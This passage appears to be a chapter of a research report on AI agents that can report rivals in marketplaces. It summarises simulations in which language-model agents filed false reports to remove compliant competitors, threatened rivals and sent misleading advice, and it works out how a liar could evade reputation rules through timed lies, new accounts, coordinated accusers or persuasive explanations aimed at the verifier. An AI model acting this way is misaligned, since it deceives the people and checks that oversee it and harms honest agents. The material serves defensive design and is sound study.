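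PeerReview, a system that Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, relies on signatures. Each machine logs every message it sends and receives, and regularly signs a short code computed from the whole log. If it later alters an entry, the log no longer matches the signed code. Other machines, called witnesses, replay the log through a copy of the program that the machine is supposed to run. If the replay produces messages that differ from those in the log, the signed log proves the violation to anyone who repeats the check. A lying witness can't manufacture such proof against an honest machine. If a machine doesn't respond to a request for its log, the others can only suspect it until it does.

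Proof-of-stake blockchains are shared records of transactions. Computers called validators put up a deposit and vote on which block of transactions comes next. *Slashing is Not Required to Solve Nothing-at-Stake* explains that the usual response to a validator voting for two conflicting versions of the record is *slashing*, which means taking some or all of its deposit. The accuser presents two contradictory messages signed with the same validator's key, and software checks them without having to trust the accuser. A competitor can't fake this evidence without stealing the key, but an honest operator can produce it by mistakenly running the same validator on two computers.

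Many violations leave no such proof. Moore and colleagues note that it is hard to prove that a machine is deliberately dropping occasional messages, because messages get lost for many innocent reasons. *Low-cost attacks on Ethereum 2.0* (2021) analyses an attacker who holds 30% of the deposits on Ethereum, a large blockchain. The attacker can delay the network by releasing blocks late and withholding votes, without signing anything contradictory.

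If the headphone marketplace required agents to sign every message to a customer, the evidence against B would depend on what B did:

| What B does | What a signed record proves |
|---|---|
| Tells one customer that a model is waterproof and another that it isn't | The contradiction |
| Alters its log after a complaint | The alteration, if someone kept an earlier signed code |
| Ignores a customer's question | Nothing, if the question may have been lost |
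| Sends a safety warning too late | The wording, but not when it arrived |
| Calls the headphones "fine in any weather" | The wording, but not whether it is deceptive |

Signatures would therefore stop A from inventing a quotation, and a complete signed log would reveal any sentence that A left out. Neither would stop A from exaggerating how serious a real sentence was. Replaying a log is also less useful with language models, which can give different answers to the same question. If a replay of B's conversation produces a different sales pitch, that doesn't show that B broke a rule.

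### Driving competitors out

Validators share rewards, so each can gain when others leave. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes how some could exploit this by making validation unprofitable for the rest, even at a cost to themselves. In the simplest case, N validators share a fixed reward, and an attacker who controls just over half of them refuses to include the others' messages. The victims earn nothing and eventually quit, and the attacker's share rises from about half of the reward to all of it. The attacker doesn't have to accuse the victims, because excluding their messages makes them look absent, and the payment rules give absent validators nothing.

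Buterin measures such attacks by their griefing factor, the number of dollars others lose for each dollar the attacker loses. In the simple case the attacker loses nothing, so the factor is infinite. The blockchain can lower it by cutting everyone's pay when some validators seem to be missing. Suppose 100 validators normally earn $1 each, and an attacker with 50 of them blocks ten others. The ten lose $10, and the remaining 90 each earn 90 cents. The attacker loses $5 and everyone else loses $14, so the griefing factor is 2.8.

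An attacker may accept that loss if enough victims leave. Suppose an attack costs victims 3% of their income and the attacker 1%, and that a 1% change in pay changes the number of willing validators by 1%. If the total reward is fixed, departures raise everyone's pay by half of what the victims lost, or 1.5 points. The attacker ends up 0.5 points ahead and the remaining victims 1.5 points behind. If the total reward grows with the square root of the number of validators, departures raise pay by only 1 point and the attacker breaks even. If each validator's pay doesn't depend on the number of validators, the attacker loses 1%.

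The blockchain's designers can choose among these payment rules, but a marketplace with a limited number of customers has to use something close to the fixed reward. Buterin's other remedies slow the attack or help victims resist it. The blockchain can limit how fast validators leave, or freeze withdrawals during an attack, so that the attacker bears the costs for longer. New validators can also agree to join only if enough others join with them. Buterin considers none of these defences perfect.

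False reports could drive out a competitor in the same way, even if the verifier rejected every one. Suppose the marketplace suspends B for a day whenever A reports it, and B costs $20 a day to run even while suspended. If A reports B every other day, B's average income falls from $30 to $15 a day, which is below its running cost, so B's owner has a reason to withdraw it. Each rejected report costs A $15.40, using the $1 filing cost and $14.40 penalty from the earlier example of a marketplace that halts first and checks later. A earns an extra $10 while B is suspended, so its net loss is $5.40 per report, or $81 over a month. If B's owner then withdraws B, A earns an extra $10 a day and recovers the $81 in just over eight days.

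## Simulations of competing language-model agents that can report each other

The economic models and network protocols described so far mostly assume that a party will lie when it benefits from lying. Few experiments have tested whether language-model agents do this by letting them report each other. In the deposit scheme of Liu and colleagues, the experimenters decided in advance who would lie. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let the language models make more of the decisions. Its agents contributed to a common pot, and those that had joined a group with sanctions could then pay to reward or punish other members. But punishing a member didn't involve any claim about what that member had done, so the punishments couldn't be false accusations.

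*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes the most direct test. Agents competed under a set of rules and could report any rival. Every report removed the agent it named. Some agents used reports to get rid of rivals that had apparently broken no rule, although nobody had trained or told them to do so.

### The three environments

Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds. In every round, an agent read the previous round's results, wrote out its reasoning and then acted. Its prompt contained a goal, the rules (which the researchers call norms) and its own record of the last five rounds.

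In the social media environment, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertised a different product in a post of up to 200 words. A language model played 64 users, each of whom voted for one post or abstained. An agent's reward was the number of votes it received. Agents saw their own score and the most popular posts of the previous round. The nine norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned practices such as deceptive claims and discriminatory advertising.

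In the chatbot environment, the same numbers of agents met in random pairs. Both agents in a pair answered the same user request, five simulated users voted, and the winner earned one point. Agents saw their last opponent's answer and a leaderboard. The norms came from OpenAI's policies and included being helpful, being accurate and avoiding harm.

In the fishery, between 4 and 20 agents shared a lake that held 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 fish a round, and its reward was its catch. The remaining fish then multiplied, adding

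0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000)

to a stock of P. The growth peaks at 225 fish a round when the lake is half full. If fewer than 100 fish remained, the fishery collapsed and nobody earned anything more. Everyone could see what everyone else had caught. The norms, adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fishing, required sustainable catches and honest reporting.

To report a rival, an agent named it and gave a reason. The prompt described reporting violations as every agent's responsibility and warned that a report might get the target banned. In the basic version of the experiment, the system permanently removed every reported agent, whatever the reason given. Filing a report was free, and agents were never told who had reported whom. Since an agent could report any number of rivals at once, one agent could have removed all its rivals in a single round with false reports.

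### Two kinds of bad agent

Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. In the main experiments, all ran on versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and modify). The researchers made bad agents in two ways.

The first was finetuning, or further training on a small, specialised set of examples. The researchers used 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned advertising, fishing or reporting. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents were trained on the same amount of good advice and secure code, so any difference between the two groups comes from the content of the examples.

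The second was prompting. Ye and Steinhardt wrote three prompts of increasing explicitness:

- The aggressive prompt describes a contest in which winning is all that matters and tells the agent to drop every ethical constraint. It doesn't mention enforcement, though it does predict that the other agents will be eliminated.
- The second prompt adds that rules about violations can be used to remove competitors, and that the agent should make its tricks look reasonable.
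- The third also names the report tool and tells the agent to use it.

The second prompt leaves the agent little to work out except which tool to use, though Ye and Steinhardt call it subtle. The good agents in these runs were asked, in a friendly prompt, to follow the norms and report violations.

### Who filed false reports

Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each agent had broken a norm. They counted a report as accurate if GPT-5-mini had flagged the reported agent and as false if it hadn't.

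In the social media and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents filed mostly false reports, while good agents filed few. In the fishery, the same bad agents reported mostly accurately.

Agents given the aggressive prompt filed only modestly more false reports than good agents in the social media and chatbot environments. They approached the level of the finetuned agents only when the prompt also suggested removing competitors. In the fishery, the aggressive prompt alone produced far more false reports than finetuning did. The differences between prompted and finetuned agents may come partly from the models, since the finetuned agents used a version of Qwen that follows instructions directly and the prompted agents used one that reasons at length first.

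The finetuned agents' false reports removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the social media and chatbot environments. To summarise a whole run in one number, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, then compared the area under that curve with the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. If both kinds of agent disappeared at steady rates, a score of 2 would mean that violators went twice as fast. These are the scores when every report removed its target:

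| Bad agents | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Aggressive prompt | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Prompt suggesting removal of rivals | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Prompt naming the report tool | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

In five of the twelve cases, the operator would have done better by removing agents at random. With the aggressive prompt, the fishery had no agents left within three rounds, because they reported each other before overfishing could have much effect.

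In the scoring, an agent counts as compliant if it broke no norm during the run. Agents removed in the second round had little time to break one, so some might have cheated later. Removing them was still a false halt, because they had followed the rules until then.

Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found the same pattern. Bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones in the social media and chatbot environments, but mostly accurate ones in the fishery. The pattern therefore isn't limited to Qwen, although both experiments used the same environments, training data and judge.

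Ye and Steinhardt also varied the amount of finetuning in the social media environment. As the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 20,000, good agents filed more accurate reports and bad agents filed more false ones. After 1,000 examples, neither group filed any reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents having had too little training to use the tools coherently. Another possibility is that the original Qwen model rarely reports anyone, since 1,000 examples amount to only 125 updates and the finetuned model was probably still close to the original.

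### Whether reporting followed the payoffs

Ye and Steinhardt think the finetuned agents behave strategically. They argue that in the social media and chatbot environments, an agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the norms. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces everyone else's future catches, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report real violators.

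Suppose eight agents keep the lake half full, which under the fishery's growth formula lets them take 225 fish a round indefinitely. If one takes 100, the other seven share 125, or about 18 each. A true report that removes the overfisher raises each remaining agent's catch to about 32, a gain of about 14 fish a round, while a false report that removes a careful agent raises each remaining careful agent's catch to only about 21, a gain of about 3.

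But 3 fish are still better than none, and agents gave up nothing by reporting. An agent that cared only about its catch would have reported the careful agents too, as the aggressively prompted agents did. Strategy alone therefore doesn't explain why the finetuned agents were so accurate.

Violations were also easier to see in the fishery, where each agent knew every other agent's catch. Chatbot agents saw only one opponent's answer per round, and social media agents saw only the most popular posts. Violators were also more common in the fishery than in the social media environment. The judge flagged 55% of a sample of agents in the fishery, compared with 31% in the social media environment, so even random accusations would have been right more often in the fishery. The share of violators can't explain the difference between the fishery and the chatbots, since the judge flagged 56% of chatbot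 agents.

The chatbot environment gives another reason to doubt that the false reports were strategic. With 16 agents, there are eight matches a round, and an average agent wins about half of its matches. If two average rivals are removed, there are seven matches a round, and the agent still wins about half of its own. Removing a rival raises an agent's expected reward only if that rival was stronger than average, though it may also improve the agent's place on the leaderboard. The finetuned agents nevertheless filed many false reports in this environment.

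Their instructions may have encouraged this. In early trials, chatbot agents seldom thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to consider both how to move up the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Good and bad agents received the same reminder, so it can't explain the difference between them. But it mentioned winning and reporting together, and bad agents might have connected the two less often without it.

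The number of competitors had no clear effect on false reporting in any of the three environments, and neither did showing social media agents 16 popular posts instead of 4. The first result seems to contradict the economic theory, in which a survivor's gain from a halt is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of agents. If 64 votes are split evenly among 16 agents each round, removing one rival in the first round gives each survivor about 3.7 extra votes over the remaining 14 rounds. With 64 agents, the gain is about 0.2 votes.

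Ye and Steinhardt offer two interpretations of this result. False reporting may be worthwhile whenever the rules allow it, regardless of the number of competitors, or current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust their strategy to that number.

The first reading is compatible with the theory, which predicts fewer false reports in larger markets only if agents lose something by reporting. Here they lost nothing by filing, the penalty was zero, and every report succeeded, so even a gain of 0.2 votes made a false report worthwhile. Requiring agents to give up one vote to file a report would distinguish the two readings, because a false report in the first round would still be worthwhile with 16 agents, but not with 32 or 64.

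Other experiments give mixed evidence for the second reading. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had older Qwen models play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not cut their contributions when told that a round was the last. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game without working out its details. Similarly, an agent that recognises a contest may report its rivals whether it has 15 or 63.

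*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) suggests that agents can respond to payoffs. Its simulated sellers weren't told to exploit the market's reputation system, but when the researchers probed their intentions, every seller planned to cheat shortly before leaving the market. Only 23% and 16% showed signs of planning to exploit two other weaknesses. The sellers seemed to choose the moment when cheating was least risky. Ye and Steinhardt's agents didn't respond to the size of the market, but an operator can't rely on other agents to ignore payoffs.

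### How many of the false reports were false

The count of false reports depends on the judge, which missed some violations. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive judge, the stronger model GPT-5.4, which read whole transcripts using detailed instructions. Of the agents that the stronger judge considered violators, the ordinary judge missed 24% in the social media environment, 20% among the chatbots and 24% in the fishery.

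The misses matter because a true report about one of these agents counts as false. The comparison shows how common they were among the agents that the ordinary judge had cleared:

| Environment | Agents cleared by the ordinary judge | Violators among them, according to the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 621 | 83 (13%) |
| Chatbots | 389 | 110 (28%) |
| Fishery | 218 | 81 (37%) |

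If bad agents chose their targets at random from the cleared agents, about 13% of their "false" reports in the social media environment would be true. For half of them to be true, a missed violator would have to attract more than six times as many reports as a compliant agent. That is unlikely, given the reasons some of these agents wrote down. The chatbot result is less certain, since a ratio of 2.5 would be enough to make half of the reports true.

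Mistakes in the other direction were rarer. The stronger judge cleared 6% of the agents that the ordinary judge had flagged in the social media environment, 12% among the chatbots and 3% in the fishery, so some reports that counted as accurate were false. The stronger judge is also a language model, so its verdicts could be wrong too.

The ordinary judge could also answer that it was unsure, which Ye and Steinhardt counted as no violation. The reports they classed as false therefore include exaggerated reports of doubtful breaches as well as fabrications. Among the chatbots, they may also include honest disagreements, because the norms told agents to be useful and accurate, and an agent that reported a rival for a vague answer might have been applying the rules as written.

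The judge also read each agent's private reasoning, which competitors could not see. An agent might therefore report a suspicious post in good faith and be wrong, or report a rival on a whim and happen to be right because the rival had privately planned a deception.

### Error and intent

A false report can come from carelessness, and a model trained to give bad advice might simply be bad at recognising violations. Teo gives an example of models harming compliant agents without an obvious motive. In one version of the shared-pot game, players could anonymously pay one token to make another player lose three. Several of the Qwen models punished the players that had contributed most, although they gained nothing directly from it. Teo found that neither retaliation nor the wording of the instructions explained their choice of target. The largest model instead tended to punish players that had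 contributed little.

The reasoning of Ye and Steinhardt's agents is better evidence of intent. The stronger judge read the transcripts of 896 social media agents and sorted the agents into three groups. Agents in the first group explicitly linked a report to a competitive advantage. The second group held suspicious cases, such as an agent that called another its main rival and later reported it for something minor. The third group held all other agents, including those that never reported.

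Finetuned bad agents fell into the first two groups much more often than good agents. One wrote that it would report Agent 6 because a post about a speaker might be taking its customers. Another reported Agent 58 because their products competed and "it's always good to eliminate competition". Their stated reasons had nothing to do with deception, so these agents had not mistaken a compliant post for a deceptive one.

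Ye and Steinhardt note that agents can act strategically without writing it down, so the count may be too low. But it may overstate false accusations, because the judge was instructed to put an agent in the first group if it mentioned a competitive benefit, even if its target really had broken a norm. The group therefore includes true reports made for selfish reasons, which an operator would want to receive. The judge also sorted whole transcripts rather than single reports, so the result doesn't show what share of false reports were deliberate.

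A few bad agents also used private messages against their competitors, though Ye and Steinhardt describe such messages as rare. Some social media agents threatened rivals or asked other agents to report a third party. In the fishery, some threatened to report a competitor as leverage, much like the blackmail in Buccirossi and colleagues' model. Some chatbot agents sent opponents misleading advice meant to elicit a weaker answer or one that broke a norm. Advice that leads an opponent to break a norm is especially awkward for a verifier, because the violation would be real even though the accuser had provoked it.

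### What the design leaves open

The simulations show how bad agents behave but not how common they are, because half of the agents were designed to be bad. The share of bad agents also affects how much damage they cause. If each bad agent files one false report every ten rounds, eight of them file 12 in a 15-round run, while a single bad agent files one or two. Under a rule that removes every reported agent, even one or two false reports do harm, but they wouldn't remove all 16 agents from the market.

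The agents also stayed good or bad throughout. NYU Shanghai's *The Good, the Bad, and the Undecided* describes a project on peer reporting that also examines how harmful behaviour spreads between agents. If compliant agents began to copy successful liars, a few bad agents could have a larger effect than expected from their initial share.

Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A more capable model might recognise real violations more reliably and file fewer mistaken reports. If it set out to remove a rival, it might also calculate the gain more accurately and hide its reasons. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger, or whether a leading model with ordinary training would file false reports at all. Developers don't deliberately train their products on bad advice, but Ye and Steinhardt cite evidence that similar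 misbehaviour can emerge when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks.

The agents also had little opportunity to learn from their reports. They could see which agents had disappeared, but their models did not change during a run. A company that trained a shopping agent to increase sales might unintentionally reinforce false reporting, because sales would rise whenever a rival was halted. Ye and Steinhardt did not test this kind of training.

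Immediate removal made lying unusually easy. An agent didn't have to forge a transcript, persuade anyone or risk a penalty, so its false reports are weak evidence of how well it could deceive a verifier. The lack of a penalty could also make honest agents less careful. Ye and Steinhardt then tested rules that check reports or hold accusers responsible for them, which the next section compares.

Removal was also permanent, so a removed agent could not retaliate, and agents didn't know who had accused them. In a real market, an agent returning from a two-day suspension might report the rival it suspected.

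## Simulations comparing ways to handle reports

Ye and Steinhardt reran their simulations under four other rules for how the platform handles reports, looking for one that would remove violators without letting bad agents remove their rivals. Everything else stayed the same, including the agents, environments, random seeds and the penalty of permanent removal.

### The five rules

Under the Naive rule, which produced the results described so far, the platform removes any agent that another agent reports.

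The Checked rule adds a verifier, Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the agents' models. It receives the norms, the accuser's stated reason and the target's visible actions over the last three rounds, and outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. The platform removes the target only if the output is 1, meaning a clear violation. There is no penalty for a rejected report, so the accuser can report the same rival again in the next round. If the verifier accepted one false report in ten and its errors were independent, an agent that reported B in 14 successive rounds would have a 77% chance of getting B removed.

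Backfire closes that loophole by removing the accuser whenever the verifier rejects its report. It is milder than the joint removal used in some computer networks because an accuser whose report succeeds can stay.

RepVote keeps a record of each accuser. An agent with v accepted reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

which is the beta formula with starting values of 2 and 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When that score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target. The platform then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed and resets the score to zero. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone. After one rejected report, its reputation falls to 2/4, or 1/2, and its next report triggers a check only if another report adds to it. However many agents accuse B, the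 platform removes it only if the verifier finds a violation.

EscRepVote makes each further rejected report cost more. With a penalty factor of 3, the first one counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, which gives a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

One rejected report now lowers a new agent from 2/3 to 2/6, or 1/3. The table compares both rules with an intermediate one that Ye and Steinhardt analysed, in which every rejected report counts as 3.

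| Rejected reports by a new agent | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

### How many lies an agent can afford

A liar can protect its reputation by mixing false reports with true ones. If P is the total penalty for its rejected reports, its reputation stays at 2/3 or above as long as

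(2 + v)/(3 + v + P) ≥ 2/3, or v ≥ 2P.

Under RepVote, P is f, so two accepted reports make up for each rejected one, and a third of the agent's reports can be false. With the fixed penalty, P is 3f, so the agent needs six accepted reports to make up for each lie, and one report in seven can be false. Under EscRepVote, P is 3f(f + 1)/2, so the agent needs 3f(f + 1) accepted reports, a number that grows with the square of the number of lies.

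An agent that files 300 reports can therefore include 100 false ones under RepVote, about 43 under the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. Under EscRepVote, nine false reports require 270 accepted ones, for a total of 279. A tenth would raise the requirement to 330 accepted reports, which is more than the agent files.

The agent can't do better than to file all its true reports first and its false ones afterwards. The penalty only grows, so if the agent has enough accepted reports to cover its last false report, it had enough to cover every earlier one. Whether it can cover all its false reports therefore depends only on the totals.

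In the long run, the escalating penalty would push an agent's reputation towards zero if any fixed share of its reports were false, however small, because accepted reports grow in proportion to the total number of reports while the penalty grows with the square of that total. An agent whose reports are false half the time would settle at 0.5 under RepVote and 0.25 under the fixed penalty.

In this analysis, a false report is one that the verifier rejects, so it removes nobody. The damage comes from lies the verifier accepts, which also improve the liar's record. If the verifier accepts one lie in ten, a liar who has 100 lies rejected gets about 11 accepted, one with 43 rejected gets about 5, and one with 9 rejected gets 1. Escalation would thus cut a busy liar's false halts from about 11 to 1.

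### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested every rule in three environments with four kinds of bad agent, using the score from the previous section, which they call normalised AUC (area under the curve). The score measures how well a rule separates violators from compliant agents, not how many violators it removes. If a rule removes agents at steady rates until 20% of compliant agents and 80% of violators are gone, the area under its curve is 0.08, compared with 0.02 for random removal, so it scores 4. A rule that removes only 5% of compliant agents and 20% of violators, also at steady rates, scores 4 too, although it leaves most violators in place.

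| Environment and bad agents | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, aggressive prompt | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, prompt suggesting removal of rivals | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, prompt naming the report tool | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
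| Chatbots, aggressive prompt | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, prompt suggesting removal of rivals | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, prompt naming the report tool | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, aggressive prompt | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, prompt suggesting removal of rivals | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, prompt naming the report tool | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

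EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. But Backfire came first more often, in five settings compared with EscRepVote's four. In all five, the researchers had prompted the bad agents to get rid of rivals. Those agents filed so many false reports that removing agents whose accusations failed was a quick way to remove violators.

With the finetuned chatbot agents, Backfire scored 0.72, the lowest of any rule and worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt explain that Backfire removes honest accusers whenever they or the verifier make a mistake, even when lies are rare. In the social media runs with the aggressive prompt, Backfire removed about as many violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many compliant agents.

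Even the small verifier helped in every setting except the fishery with the most explicit prompt, where Checked and Naive both scored 0.92 to two decimal places.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Ye and Steinhardt averaged eight runs per setting, but only four when they tested other penalty factors for EscRepVote. With four runs and the factor still at 3, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 for the finetuned social media agents and 3.13 instead of 3.93 for the aggressively prompted chatbots. One of its second-place scores in the main comparison was only 0.06 ahead of Backfire's. But the differences between Backfire's best and worst results are too large to dismiss as noise, and so is the gap between 1 and each of EscRepVote's scores.

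The same test supports a penalty factor above 1 but not any exact value. A factor of 3 gave the best score in six of nine settings, and a factor of 1 was not best in any. For aggressively prompted chatbots, the scores at factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7 were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, and this variation looks like chance.

Reputations should also reduce the verifier's work, since a known liar's report no longer triggers a check by itself. Measured by the amount of text processed, EscRepVote took up to 37% less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings and between 6% and 71% more in the other four. Averaged over all 12 settings, it used 99% as much as Checked, so the case for it depends on its accuracy. Backfire averaged about 95% and RepVote 103%. The savings may have been so small because a rule that removes fewer agents leaves more of them to file reports.

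### What honest reporters lose

Under EscRepVote, an honest agent needs six accepted reports to return its reputation to 2/3 after the verifier wrongly rejects one. The rejection lowers its reputation to 2/6, and v accepted reports then raise it to (2 + v)/(6 + v), which equals 2/3 when v is 6. Under RepVote, the agent needs only two accepted reports. After a second wrongful rejection under EscRepVote, it needs another 12, or 18 in total.

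The limit that stops a liar thus also applies to an honest agent with an imperfect verifier. The agents that report most have to be almost perfect, because the share of rejections an agent can have and still keep its starting reputation falls as it files more reports. It can have at most one rejection in 7 reports, two in 20, nine in 279 and 57 (0.6%) in about 10,000.

The verifier accepts 80% of the true reports from agent E, the flight-booking agent from the earlier examples. If every fifth report fails, E drops below 2/3 after its fifth report, recovers after its seventh, and drops again after its tenth. It never recovers again, because at its third rejection it has only 12 accepted reports and needs 18. E keeps its place in the market, but from then on its report about a deception leads to a check only if another report supports it, so a deception that only E witnessed goes unchecked.

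E would fare better under RepVote, where E's reputation would approach 0.8. Backfire would be far harsher, with a 67% chance of removing E within five reports. An operator could make EscRepVote more lenient by letting old rejections expire, but this would also give liars another chance.

### Liars who know the rules

The prompts described reporting in the same words under every rule and never mentioned that a rejected report could harm the accuser. Agents also weren't told directly whose reports the verifier had checked. The simulations therefore show how well each rule handles false reports, but not whether it discourages them or whether the penalties would also deter honest agents from reporting.

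Announcing the penalties might not be enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated AI merchants that could invent product features to win sales. Stating the penalty rule in the prompt did not lead the merchants to reason about correcting their own behaviour. They did so when they received a short note, after their rating fell, that suggested reconsidering whatever might have lowered it. Merchants that received these notes invented far fewer features than merchants whose ratings never fell. An agent can't respond this way if it never learns that its report failed.

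But an agent that understood EscRepVote could plan around it. If the platform updates reputations only after each round, a new agent can accuse all 15 of its rivals at once and at full strength. A verifier that accepts one lie in ten would remove one or two of them before the escalating penalty took effect. A more patient agent could file six true reports and save the one lie its reputation could withstand for the day before a big sale.

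In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied patient liars in a different setting, where several agents debate a question and the system combines their answers. Some agents answered honestly until they had a good reputation and then gave wrong answers. The researchers' system, MiniRep, also examines each current answer for errors and signs of manipulation, so a good record alone doesn't guarantee influence. On a set of mathematics problems, it was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier similarly examines the target itself, however good the accuser's record is. But their rules use that record to decide whether to run the verifier, so a trusted liar can still have a rival checked as many times as its reputation allows.

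### New accounts and groups of accusers

One rejected report leaves an agent with a worse reputation than a newcomer's. A liar then does better to start again with a new account, unless the account costs more than six accepted reports. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the same choice for AI agents in general, for whom cheating is worthwhile when the immediate gain exceeds the value of the lost reputation plus the cost of building a new identity. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, 63% of simulated sellers showed signs of planning to return under a new identity.

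New accounts are already a problem in practice. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents, on three blockchains. On these, 59%, 74% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated Sybil identities (multiple accounts controlled by one party). Building or destroying a reputation typically cost about 5.5 cents on one blockchain and less than half a cent on the other two. These were ratings rather than accusations, but accusations would cost the same in a halting scheme open to anyone.

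An operator could instead judge accounts by whom they have traded with. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by tracing payments from a buyer's trusted contacts, so invented accounts that only pay each other add little to the seller's rating. In its simulations, these ratings were about 23 times as hard to manipulate as ratings based on similarity between buyers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identity checks and also using account details and behaviour to look for groups of linked accounts.

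Several accusers can also share the penalties. EscRepVote adds 165 to the denominator of an agent's reputation if that agent files ten rejected reports, but only 3 to each agent's denominator if ten agents file one each. Every new accuser can trigger another check of B. If a verifier accepts one false report in ten and its errors are independent, it would accept at least one of seven false reports 52% of the time. MiniRep limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, and a platform could similarly count rejected reports against an owner rather than an account.

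*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested coordinated false criticism. Its agents read public gossip before deciding whether to help each other. Two attackers praised each other, falsely criticised honest agents and never helped anyone. With most of the language models tested, the honest agents ended up better off than the attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. That defence takes time, so it can't protect an agent that a platform has already removed.

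### Misleading the verifier

The verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations reads the accuser's stated reason and could be swayed by it, but they did not test agents that set out to deceive the verifier. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques and found that the judges could be misled, as its title indicates. A platform could have its verifier examine B's messages before it sees A's accusation, but then the verifier might miss a real violation that A had spotted.

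Small verifiers may also be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer, and those models have more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B. It isn't clear whether such leniency would favour accusers or targets here, because a verifier could accept accusations too readily and halt innocent agents, or accept a target's conduct too readily and let violators stay.

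### Suspension instead of removal

Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension, or limits on how often an agent can act, as alternatives to removal. They expect milder penalties to reduce the harm from false reports but also to weaken deterrence. They did not test either alternative.

In the headphone market, if the operator suspends B for only one day, A's one-in-ten chance of gaining $10 just covers the $1 filing cost, so the operator needs no penalty for false reports. A five-day suspension requires a penalty of $4.40. But the shorter suspension also deters less deception, because it costs B $30 instead of $150. If the operator suspends 60% of violators and 5% of compliant agents, a one-day suspension deters only deceptions worth less than $16.50, while a five-day suspension deters those worth up to $82.50.

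Penalties can rise with repeated violations. Idowu and colleagues propose withdrawing an agent's tools or communication channels first and barring it permanently only for repeated or severe violations. There is little evidence on how such escalating penalties would work. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) included them in a 500-round simulation, but no agent reached the first step, partly because the reputation system had already reduced the influence of agents that misbehaved.

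Yang and colleagues tested a penalty that lowers a seller's rating, and so its sales, without halting the seller. The rating falls only when the complaint rate exceeds a tolerance of about 7.5%, which protects honest sellers from buyers who complain by mistake. This rule best balanced protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers with all four language models. However, the mistaken complaints in their model were spread among sellers, whereas a rival would aim its complaints at one. If B has 250 customers a day, 19 false complaints are enough to exceed the tolerance.

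Another option is to penalize a seller for a single false claim instead of halting it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, sellers could back a claim with a deposit that went to the buyer, less a small fee, if the claim proved false. Sales of misrepresented goods fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. A seller that lost its deposit could keep trading, so a competitor would gain much less from a false challenge than from getting the seller halted. Deposits work only for claims that someone can test, such as whether headphones survive a swim.

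### Extra checks on reports against rivals

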